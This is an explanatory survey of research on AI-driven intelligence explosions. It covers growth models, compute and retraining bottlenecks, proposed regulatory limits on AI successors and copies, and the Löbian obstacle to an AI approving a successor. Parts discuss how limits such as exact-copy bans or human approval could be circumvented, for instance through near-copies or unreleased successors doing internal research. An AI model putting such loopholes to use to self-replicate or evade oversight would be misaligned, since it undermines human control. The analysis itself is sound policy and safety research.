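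AI research has such limits too. Parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts, and more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. A company also couldn't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion weights, each a single 0 or 1, could have 2 to the power of 10 trillion different settings. With today's technology, storing them all would need a device so big that a beam of light sent out at the Big Bang would still have covered only a tiny fraction of its width.

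Copies of one AI have an advantage over a human team because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to jump when machines take over the research. But identical researchers have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. AI systems are currently much less varied than human teams, although further training could make them more varied.

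Trammell's model adds a quantity for the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. If these improve at least as fast as the amount of research labour, the standard result holds, and a loop with r above 1 explodes. If they improve more slowly than labour but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

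Past data therefore cannot settle the question, even if r was above 1 throughout. No AI project has ever had millions of researchers, so nobody has measured how well that many would work together. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

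### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli objects to Jones's equation for a different reason. If only the total amount of research labour matters, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

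His model divides AI research into many tasks. He defines capability as the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output AI produces per unit of compute on those it can do. Humans must do the rest, and the numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for a lack of work on another, just as extra cooks can't fully make up for a lack of waiters.

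Both quantities improve with the level of technology, A. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do is A^(−μ). Research output takes the place of L in Jones's equation. Tadepalli proves that growth keeps accelerating on fixed compute and human labour only if two conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If A simply measures efficiency, η is 1 and the condition becomes the earlier one, λ > β. The second condition requires the human share of the work to shrink fast enough. The parameter σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another.

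Efficiency alone fails because the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and never learns the others. If tasks can't replace each other at all, even unlimited AI labour makes research at most ten times as productive as it would be with humans alone, because the humans can concentrate on a tenth of the work. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. This limit stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth eventually slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly come to dominate the total.

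More capable AI isn't enough without more labour. Suppose there are 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. However many tasks the AI learns, total research output can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, because each new task takes compute away from the others. Learning new tasks helps at first because the AI can take over work that there were too few humans to do. But a workforce with a fixed maximum can't maintain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find, just as a constant human population can't in Jones's equation.

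### How close the conditions are

Tadepalli turns each condition into a rate of return that must be greater than 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In his central estimate, each year AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff has become about 2.4 times as large. That gives a return of 1.07, barely above 1.

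The return on capability is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. He uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He also assumes that AI learns short tasks before long ones, and calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. If half of all work still needed humans, one doubling would reduce that share to 20% and a second to 8%. The resulting return is 3.45.

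To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulated cases with different values for the inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of cases above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose to represent the published evidence, and he considers the data too noisy for a precise probability. The estimates of efficiency growth from his four sources differ by more than a factor of ten. The data also cover different periods, since his main measure of efficiency starts in April 2024 and most of the data on staff growth start in late 2022.

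He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle. It has the lower return in 80% of the cases. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

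This ranking still depends on how well METR's tasks represent AI research. If the tasks AI has yet to learn are unusually hard, rather than just longer, the return on capability could be much lower than 3.45. Choosing a research direction, for example, may take an expert five minutes but depend on years of experience.

### Whether efficiency means copying

Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. His model requires such gains for an explosion, but they can come from sources other than copying. He counts any increase in useful output per unit of compute on a task that AI can already do. Writing better code with the same compute therefore qualifies, as does an agent doing twice as much work on the same chips because it runs twice as fast.

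He bases his main estimate of efficiency growth on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of science questions. A developer could use the savings to run more instances, let one instance think for longer, or make it faster, as far as the hardware allows. The estimate doesn't depend on this choice. The model also doesn't require an agent that can copy itself, since an operator could start the additional instances.

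Copying without improving the software would not even satisfy his first condition. In the model, AI labour equals efficiency times compute, and starting another copy on the same chips changes neither. Better software makes extra copies possible by freeing some of the chips.

Tadepalli suggests that a government could prevent a software-driven explosion by limiting efficiency growth. In the model, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6% would be enough at his central estimate. A ban on copies would be much less effective because it would not limit gains in speed and quality.

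Efficiency is important in his model partly because he assumes fixed compute. If AI and robots built more chips, the number of researchers could grow without any gain in efficiency, and copying would matter more than it does in the model. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the results leave out a possible shortage of compute for their experiments.

The second condition depends on the tasks being complements. The closer σ is to 1, the less the human share has to shrink. If σ were greater than 1, enough work on the automated tasks could make up for the others, and fast efficiency growth would suffice. In the model, AI also never takes over all of the research. If it did, no human tasks would be left to slow progress, and efficiency would again be the main question, as in Eth and Davidson's analysis.

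Another limitation is that Tadepalli defines capability to include only tasks that humans can already do. A system with far better research judgement than any person would count only as more efficient at choosing what to study. Tadepalli accepts that his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. In such an explosion, one excellent successor might achieve what no number of copies of its predecessor could.

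## Which limits on making successors would stop the growth

In the standard example of singular growth, each machine is twice as fast as the one before it. The wait for the next machine falls from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and so on, so speed passes every finite level before month 48. Many things could interfere with this process, such as a new law or a shortage of chips. Some limits that sound strict would hardly slow it, but a modest fixed delay in making each machine would mean the growth was no longer singular.

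### No exact copies

A ban on exact copies would not affect a line of single successors, because such a line contains no copies. A developer with a large population of copies could get round the ban by changing each one slightly. If a model has ten trillion weights, altering a different weight in each copy would give ten trillion distinct systems that all do research about as well as the original.

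Larger changes might even speed up research, because they could reduce the shared blind spots that Trammell expects in identical AI researchers.

This loophole would be hard to close. Comparing weights could miss a new model trained to imitate an old one, since the two may behave alike with entirely different weights. Comparing behaviour would wrongly catch systems that resemble each other only because both do the job well. Even a ban on storing the weights twice would leave a gap, since a server can work on many tasks at once with a single stored set. A limit on the total computing power for AI research would avoid these problems, but it would restrict compute rather than copying.

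### One successor each, and no surviving parents

Suppose each system may make only one other system, ever, and copies count toward the limit. If one system starts the process and the older ones keep running, their number rises by one per generation, so there are 25 after 24 generations. If the rule instead allows each system to make one other system *per generation*, the number doubles each time and reaches almost 17 million over the same period. Neither rule affects the line of single successors, because no machine in it makes more than one.

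A rule that parents must shut down also does little by itself to stop the growth. If every system leaves two successors before it shuts down, the population still doubles each generation. Combining this rule with a limit of one successor per system would keep the number of systems constant, and growth would then have to come from improvements in their speed and quality.

The amount of labour lost by shutting down the parents depends on how much faster each successor is. If each machine is twice as fast as the last, the newest is faster than all its ancestors combined (16 compared with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8), so shutting them down removes less than half of the total labour. If each is only 10% faster, a long line of ancestors could supply almost ten times as much labour as the newest machine. But a developer with a fixed stock of chips would probably still retire the ancestors to free their chips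 for the newest version.

The bigger risk is shutting the parent down too early. If the parent must stop before its successor has passed any tests, a single failed successor ends the line of successors unless people can restart it.

### A cap on each gain

Capping how much better each successor may be can bring the singularity forward. Suppose the first machine needs 24 months to double its speed. If each successor is twice as fast as the last, the waits halve each time and add up to 48 months. If the cap is 10%, the first machine needs only about 3.3 months to reach it. The next machine is 10% faster, so it makes the next gain in 3 months, and so on. These waits add up to about 36 months, so the singularity comes a year sooner. This happens because each small improvement is used at once, rather than only after the machine has doubled its speed.

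That result assumes that a small step takes proportionally less time than a large one. If every generation also needs a fixed amount of time, such as for a round of tests, smaller steps add that time more often, since a doubling takes between seven and eight steps of 10%.

A stricter limit caps the absolute gain in speed. If each machine can exceed its predecessor's speed by at most the original machine's speed, and making each successor takes the same amount of work, the time between successors shrinks too slowly for a singularity, and growth is exponential.

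### A minimum time and human approval

If people must approve each successor before it starts work, and approval takes three months, every wait in the original example becomes three months longer.

| Round | Speed after the round | Length of round (months) | End of round (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 4× | 15 | 42 |
| 3 | 8× | 9 | 51 |
| 4 | 16× | 6 | 57 |
| 5 | 32× | 4.5 | 61.5 |
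| 6 | 64× | 3.75 | 65.25 |
| 12 | 4,096× | 3.01 | 84 |
| 24 | 17 million× | 3.00 | 120 |

In month 48, when the original line passes every finite level, this one has finished only two rounds and its machine is four times as fast as the first. Growth is no longer singular, because every round takes at least three months, but it continues. The rounds soon take barely more than three months each, so speed doubles about every three months, or increases about 16-fold a year.

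*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* arrives at the same kind of limit with a smooth equation that contains a delay. Let R be the boost that AI gives to research divided by the rate at which research gets harder, and let τ be the length of a development cycle. However much research effort a developer adds, a small improvement cannot amplify itself faster than at the rate

ln R / τ

If the feedback factor R is 2 and the cycle time τ is three months, the effects double no more than once every three months. For faster growth, the developer would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

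The example of a minimum time assumes that each machine is exactly twice as fast as the last, and without that assumption the limit can be much weaker. Suppose instead that a new machine may start every three months, and that its builder works the whole time and achieves as large a gain as it can. The first successor is only 9% faster, and after 18 months speed has not quite doubled. But faster machines get more done in each period, so speed reaches 15 times the original in month 36, 57 times in month 39 and about 7,600 times in month 42. In month 45 the multiple has almost 300 digits, which no real machine could reach. The model's growth isn't singular, since speed stays finite at every date, but the minimum time would give a regulator little reassurance.

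A minimum time between successors does more to prevent a singularity than a cap on each successor's gain, but keeping growth to a known pace takes both. With three months between successors, capability could grow 16-fold in a year if each successor doubled it, but only 46% if each added 10%. A limit on capability growth per month, one of the restrictions Ord lists, would combine the two. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Either rule would need an agreed measure of capability, since a 10% rise on one measure may be a doubling on another.

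Ord also mentions enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels of capability, which would work differently from a delay in every round. Five pauses of a year each would postpone the singularity in the original example by five years, but after the last pause the waits between rounds would keep shrinking as before.

Approval delays the loop only if the developer waits for it. If an unapproved successor can already do research inside the company, the review delays only its release. The delay could also shrink if reviewers handed their work to AI. Growth would slow if reviews took longer as the machines became harder to understand. With a review of one month for the first successor, two for the second and so on, the line would finish 11 rounds in ten years instead of 24.

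Approval also differs from a simple delay because people can refuse it, which would end the line of successors. How far it limits the number of copies depends on what each approval covers. If one approval covers a whole design, a developer could start a million copies the same day, but if every copy needs its own approval, a fixed number of reviewers can approve only a fixed number of copies each year.

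### A ceiling on capability

A ceiling on capability ends the growth, but perhaps too late to matter. If the ceiling in the original example is about a thousand times the first machine's speed, the line of successors reaches it shortly before month 48, and until then it grows just as it would without a ceiling.

Ord describes several ceilings on intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn some facts, and could not reliably predict chaotic systems. The available hardware sets a lower ceiling on what any program could do, and the best neural network may fall well below it. Training data may lack the information needed for some skills. Growth could also stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion could therefore end far short of perfect intelligence.

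Forethought roughly estimated how much software and chip technology could still improve. It supposes that training the first AI as capable as top humans takes 10²⁹ calculations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human's learning. Software would have to become 100,000 times as efficient to match the brain, and Forethought guesses that it might then improve by another factor of ten million, though this is very uncertain. Together, these software gains would be a factor of a trillion, or 40 doublings. Better chip technology might add a factor of a million.

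If the recent relationship between computing and capability holds, a trillion-fold gain would produce only about four jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, according to Forethought.

The number of AIs could keep growing even if there were a limit on how capable each one could become. For example, if no AI could ever surpass the best human researcher, better software and more hardware could still support more and more AIs at that level.

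### Training each successor from scratch

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it. The paper examines the objection that the loop cannot speed up much if every successor must be trained from scratch, which currently takes about three months for a leading model.

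Forethought's simplest argument treats each generation as two steps, improving the software and then retraining. Forethought's central estimate is that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency must double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the developer must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling, used to train an equally capable model with half as much computation. The pace therefore doubles after about six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

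A numerical model gives a larger delay. It assumes that AI takes over the research suddenly, while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the compute then goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how long software takes to become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
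|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The two results differ because, if AI takes over research gradually, developers have time before full automation to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. Retraining then delays them less later. Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely if training still takes three months when full automation arrives.

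In both calculations, training can become more efficient indefinitely. The two-step argument also assumes that whenever a developer halves the computation in a training run, it can divide the run among enough chips to halve its length too. If training cannot take less than, say, two weeks, each cycle takes at least that long and there is no singularity, although software could still improve enormously before training time reaches that minimum.

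Developers may also be able to avoid some retraining by fine-tuning an existing model or giving it better tools. Chan and colleagues mention improving the same model repeatedly in this way, but add that nobody knows how far this can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. Retraining matters less for copies than for new designs, since a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows.

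### Fixed compute

AI companies use compute to train models, run them and test new ideas in experiments. In an explosion driven by software alone, the amount of compute stays fixed. More efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, but those researchers may not have enough chips for their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated whether research labour can replace compute. Researchers with little compute can think harder about which experiments to run, or test ideas on small models. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ between compute and labour is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion needs only λ > β, as in the last section. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research output.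 An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour and compute can replace each other easily.

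Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models reversed the answer. These models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate was then −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model used to estimate it, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

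Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Their more optimistic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

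Better algorithms would not automatically fix a shortage of large experiments. An improvement that doubles training efficiency helps the largest model and experiments close to its size equally, so a company that uses the gain to build more capable models can run no more of these experiments than before. If the company could get equally reliable answers from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many. But a single improvement of this kind would increase the number of possible experiments only once, and sustained acceleration would need a series of them.

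The ceiling on the speed of progress depends heavily on σ. One version of the calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, and in it unlimited numbers of superintelligent AI researchers make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour start with equal weight and σ is 0.5, the same formula allows at most a doubling. A thirtyfold speedup would still be dangerous, since a year's progress would take 12 days.

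Research published in 2026 has not settled the matter, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but other improvements show their value only at a large scale. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind most language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small gains when it uses little.

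Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that constant training compute could block an explosion driven by software alone. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the return on research, r, is half what past data suggest. Forethought's earlier central estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, below the 1 that acceleration requires.

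In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared how strong the whole loop is now with how strong it would need to be for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculated that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising. This is a rough estimate. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

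The companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Those figures would show more directly whether experiments are becoming the scarce input.

### Waiting for chips and factories

More hardware would relieve a shortage of compute, but the loops that produce it are slower than the software loop. When AI improves chip technology, Forethought expects manufacturers to need many months to adopt it in their factories and produce a useful number of chips. Expanding chip production takes years because it requires new factories.

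The time each improvement takes varies even more. Ord mentions times ranging from seconds, for an agent that redesigns the software around its own model, to decades, for a successor to the most advanced machines that print chips. An agent that can change only the software around its model will probably soon run out of useful changes, and further progress will then depend on a slower improvement loop.

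Growth might therefore come in bursts. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly until it is about a thousand times as efficient, then slows down, and the hardware loops drive growth later. In another, software and chip technology together are too weak to drive acceleration, so progress speeds up only once AI and robots also build the chips. It then goes from roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 to doublings every few months or faster.

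These delays affect a population of copies more than a line of single successors. Once a population's software is efficient and its servers are full, it can grow only when new hardware arrives. A line of single successors can use faster chips, but it doesn't need more of them unless its machines get bigger.

### Diminishing returns

Many sceptics accept that AI will help to improve AI but doubt that the loop is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a LessWrong post from the early ChatGPT period, describes a hypothetical manufacturer that puts its profits into research, becomes more efficient, earns higher profits and eventually takes over the world economy. Real companies reinvest their profits, but none has done this. In the post's example, a company spends $5 million on research that saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years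 to recover the money.

The post adds that teachers train other teachers without a runaway rise in teaching ability, and that better chips run chip-design software without causing an explosion. According to the post, a large number of AI researchers would run short of computing power for experiments and of training data above the human level, while improvements would become harder to find. AI might then only sustain the existing pace of progress for longer. The post's description of AI as useful mainly for routine coding is out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

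This is a good objection to the view that any feedback must lead to an explosion, but it is weaker as a prediction because its examples differ from automated AI research. A good teacher does not give her pupils better brains, and better chips speed up only part of chip design, while people still do much of the rest. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ because AI could take over a growing share of the work, so each advance would speed up more of the process. The dispute then depends on the value of r, and current estimates of r are close enough to 1 that either side could be right.

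The post also points out that growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off. That is almost certainly true of AI as well, but it doesn't tell us how high the curve goes. An invasive species, one of the post's own examples, stops spreading once it has filled all the available territory, but that is too late to save many of the native species.

A more recent version of the objection concerns data. Current models learn AI research largely from what people have written about it. Once AI invents new methods, there will be no such writing to learn them from, and AI still needs far more examples than a person does. Forethought agrees that this would slow progress, but argues that it would slow every stage by about the same proportion, so each step might take 50% longer and still be quicker than the one before.

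That reply works only if the handicap stays constant. If the waits are 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, making each one 50% longer moves the singularity from year 4 to year 6. If the handicap itself grows by 50% each generation, the waits shrink by only a quarter each time and the singularity comes in year 8. If it doubles each generation, every wait lasts two years and progress does not accelerate. Forethought expects AI to overcome part of the problem by developing ways to learn from fewer examples, which is plausible but untested at that level.

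*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that improvements can amplify one another across an industry even if they would fade within each company alone. Suppose an improvement at one company leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at a rival that learns from it. Each company's gains would shrink every round if it worked alone. If both companies learn from each other, their combined gains grow by 10% each round.

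### Growth that people can keep up with

Even if limits prevent a singularity, progress could still be hard to manage. The constant tenfold speed-up that Ord describes would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. Society would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond, and a few months' head start would put a company much further ahead of its rivals. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

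A minimum of one day per generation would rule out singular growth but still allow 365 doublings a year. Making every wait in the original example ten times as long would leave the growth singular but delay the singularity from year 4 to year 40, giving people much more time to prepare. If regulators decided that AI should not double in speed more than once a year, they would need to require at least a year between successors that are each twice as fast, or about seven weeks between successors that are each 10% faster.

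The table below considers each limit separately. The line is the one in which each wait is half as long as the one before. The population consists of copies whose research makes AI software more efficient, so that more of them fit on the same chips. Without the limit, the population would reach infinity in a finite time.

| Limit | Effect on a line of single successors | Effect on a growing population of copies |
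|---|---|---|
| No exact copies, but near-copies allowed | None | Almost none |
| One successor per system, ever | None | Numbers rise only steadily, so faster growth must come from speed and quality |
| Parent must shut down | None, if the successor works | None if each parent leaves at least two successors |
| Cap on the percentage gain per generation | Growth can stay singular | Growth can stay singular |
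| Ceiling on capability | Growth ends at the ceiling | Individual systems stop improving, but their number can still rise |
| Minimum time per generation | No singular growth; exponential growth if each gain is the same percentage | No singular growth, but it can still be super-exponential |
| Human approval of each successor | Same as a minimum time if approval takes a fixed time; a refusal ends the line | Same if approval covers a design; much stricter if every copy needs it |
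| Fixed compute | Little effect if small experiments are enough; otherwise growth slows and may stop accelerating | Same, and numbers rise only as software becomes more efficient |
| Training from scratch | Growth slows; not singular if training has a minimum length | Same for new designs, but no effect on copying a trained model |
| Ideas get harder to find | Acceleration stops if the difficulty rises faster than the machines' ability | Acceleration stops if β is greater than λ |

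## Whether an AI could trust a successor, and would want one

The growth models assume that a machine able to build a better one will do so. A cautious machine might choose not to, either because it cannot establish that the successor would be safe or because it expects the successor to pursue different goals. Both worries apply somewhat differently to exact copies than to improved successors.

### Löb's theorem

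Small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has a 1% chance of losing the original goals, those goals have about a 79% chance of surviving 24 generations and a 37% chance of surviving 100. Some researchers therefore studied AIs that would approve a successor only after proving mathematically that it was safe.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest version of the model failed because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

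The theorem applies to any set of axioms T that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a computer can list. Let P be any statement. Löb proved the following:

> If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only when T already proves P, although most people take it for granted that whatever they can prove is true. For example, if T proved "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1", it would in effect prove its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

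The proof uses a sentence S that says "if S is provable in T, then P". A sentence can refer to itself like this by much the same trick as a quine. Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P". The argument then has four steps:

1. If S is provable, T also proves that S is provable, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combined with what S says, this gives a proof of P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
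2. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if S is provable, then P.
3. That is exactly what S says, so the first two steps are a proof of S.
4. Since S is provable, step 2 gives P.

Every step works inside T, so T proves P.

### Why an agent could not approve its own copy

Suppose an agent acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Its attempt to approve the successor fails as follows:

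1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will act only on a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. This requires a further premise, that any action is safe if T proves it safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this premise only if it also proves that every action is safe, including setting fire to the laboratory.
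5. Sensible axioms do not prove that, so the agent never gets its premise and does not build the successor.

These steps apply even if the successor is no better than the agent. They block an exact copy and a copy that only runs faster. They also block a successor with stronger axioms, because it would accept every proof in T as well as others.

An agent can approve a successor whose axioms are suitably weaker than its own. In Myhill's sequence of machines, for example, M₁ can prove that M₀'s axioms are consistent, but M₀ cannot prove that M₁'s are. M₀ builds M₁ anyway, because its design does not require it to approve what it builds. The Löbian obstacle limits what a machine can prove about its successor, so it prevents the machine from building one only if the machine's design requires such a proof.

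In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated an agent's future self as an ordinary part of its surroundings. In their model, an agent that does nothing has chosen to rewrite itself into an identical agent. An agent that cannot approve a copy of itself therefore cannot approve its own continued operation either. This suggests that the approval rule is at fault, since the agent has discovered nothing dangerous about copies.

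An agent could avoid the problem if it could predict everything its successor would do, because it could then prove each action safe separately. But predicting an exact copy takes about as much computing as running one, and an agent can't predict a smarter successor in detail. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent that could do so would already be as smart as its successor. The agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in more general terms.

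People can reason successfully about a system whose actions they cannot predict. The page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe it would try to win.

### Ways round the obstacle

Adding an axiom that whatever the agent proves is true, including anything it proves with the new axiom, does not solve the problem. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent, so the agent could use it to prove any statement, including false ones.

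Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, a moment later it will either press the button or have found an argument that waiting longer is fine. It concludes that the button will eventually be pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent without the extra axiom cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button immediately.

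Another solution uses a sequence of axiom sets. T₀ is the standard axioms of set theory, and each later set adds the principle that whatever the previous set proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. This allows only seven rewrites, which Fallenstein and Soares do not find satisfactory.

The limit is less severe than it looks, because only the axioms get weaker. Each successor could still be faster or know more. Seven doublings of speed would make the last machine 128 times as fast as the first, and an agent could start higher, at T₁₀₀₀. However, carrying on unchanged also counts as a rewrite. An agent that had to justify its own continuation every second would use up a thousand levels in less than 17 minutes and a billion in about 32 years.

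Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of sound axiom sets, each of which can prove the next one reliable. An agent could use the sequence to approve any number of rewrites. The guarantee covers only statements that a single failure at a definite time would refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". It does not directly cover "someone eventually presses the button", because no finite wait would refute that. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that maximize their total future reward, provided the agents give distant rewards little enough weight.

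*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of knowledge and belief instead. Once an agent can form sentences about itself, Löb's theorem follows from three principles. These are that the agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows them, and knows every theorem of its own logic. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief combine these principles with others and become inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem, but any such logic has to weaken at least one of the three principles, all of which sound reasonable.

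Other researchers replaced proofs with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues still had almost the same procrastination paradox.

Demski and colleagues count one agent as trusting another if it would not modify the other given the chance. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, who choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation. Such an agent never prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But it has no later self to trust, because it has already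 made all the decisions.

A more realistic version decides separately in each situation, and its decisions can conflict. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If the agent is told which attempt it is on and expects to press red on the other, it presses red and may end up with $5. Two copies in different rooms would have the same problem. If the situations were exactly identical, the agent would press green every time.

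Demski and colleagues first assume that such clashes don't occur, then try to replace that assumption with narrower ones. According to a follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem still requires the agent to be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows. The paper tries to show that an agent without omniscience could learn to avoid harmful self-modifications, so that its average error would shrink to zero.

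These results would help an agent keep its goals, but they do not explain why it would approve a better successor. The theorem assumes an omniscient agent, which has little to gain from a faster or cleverer successor, so it leaves out the main reason for building one.

### Tests instead of proofs

People have built AI systems without proving them safe, and an AI could do the same. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available formal model of how to reason about a successor in general terms, and because an AI might still use proofs to check particular properties of its code.

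Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle affects it too. The machine may be unable to prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might happen to choose the best possible action.

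Schmidhuber also helped develop a recent descendant of the Gödel machine that relies on tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues work with coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems of this kind favoured agents with high scores on programming tests when choosing which to modify further. Wang and colleagues found that these scores can poorly predict how much an agent could go on to improve itself. A builder that tests only how well its successor works could therefore choose one that is worse at building the next.

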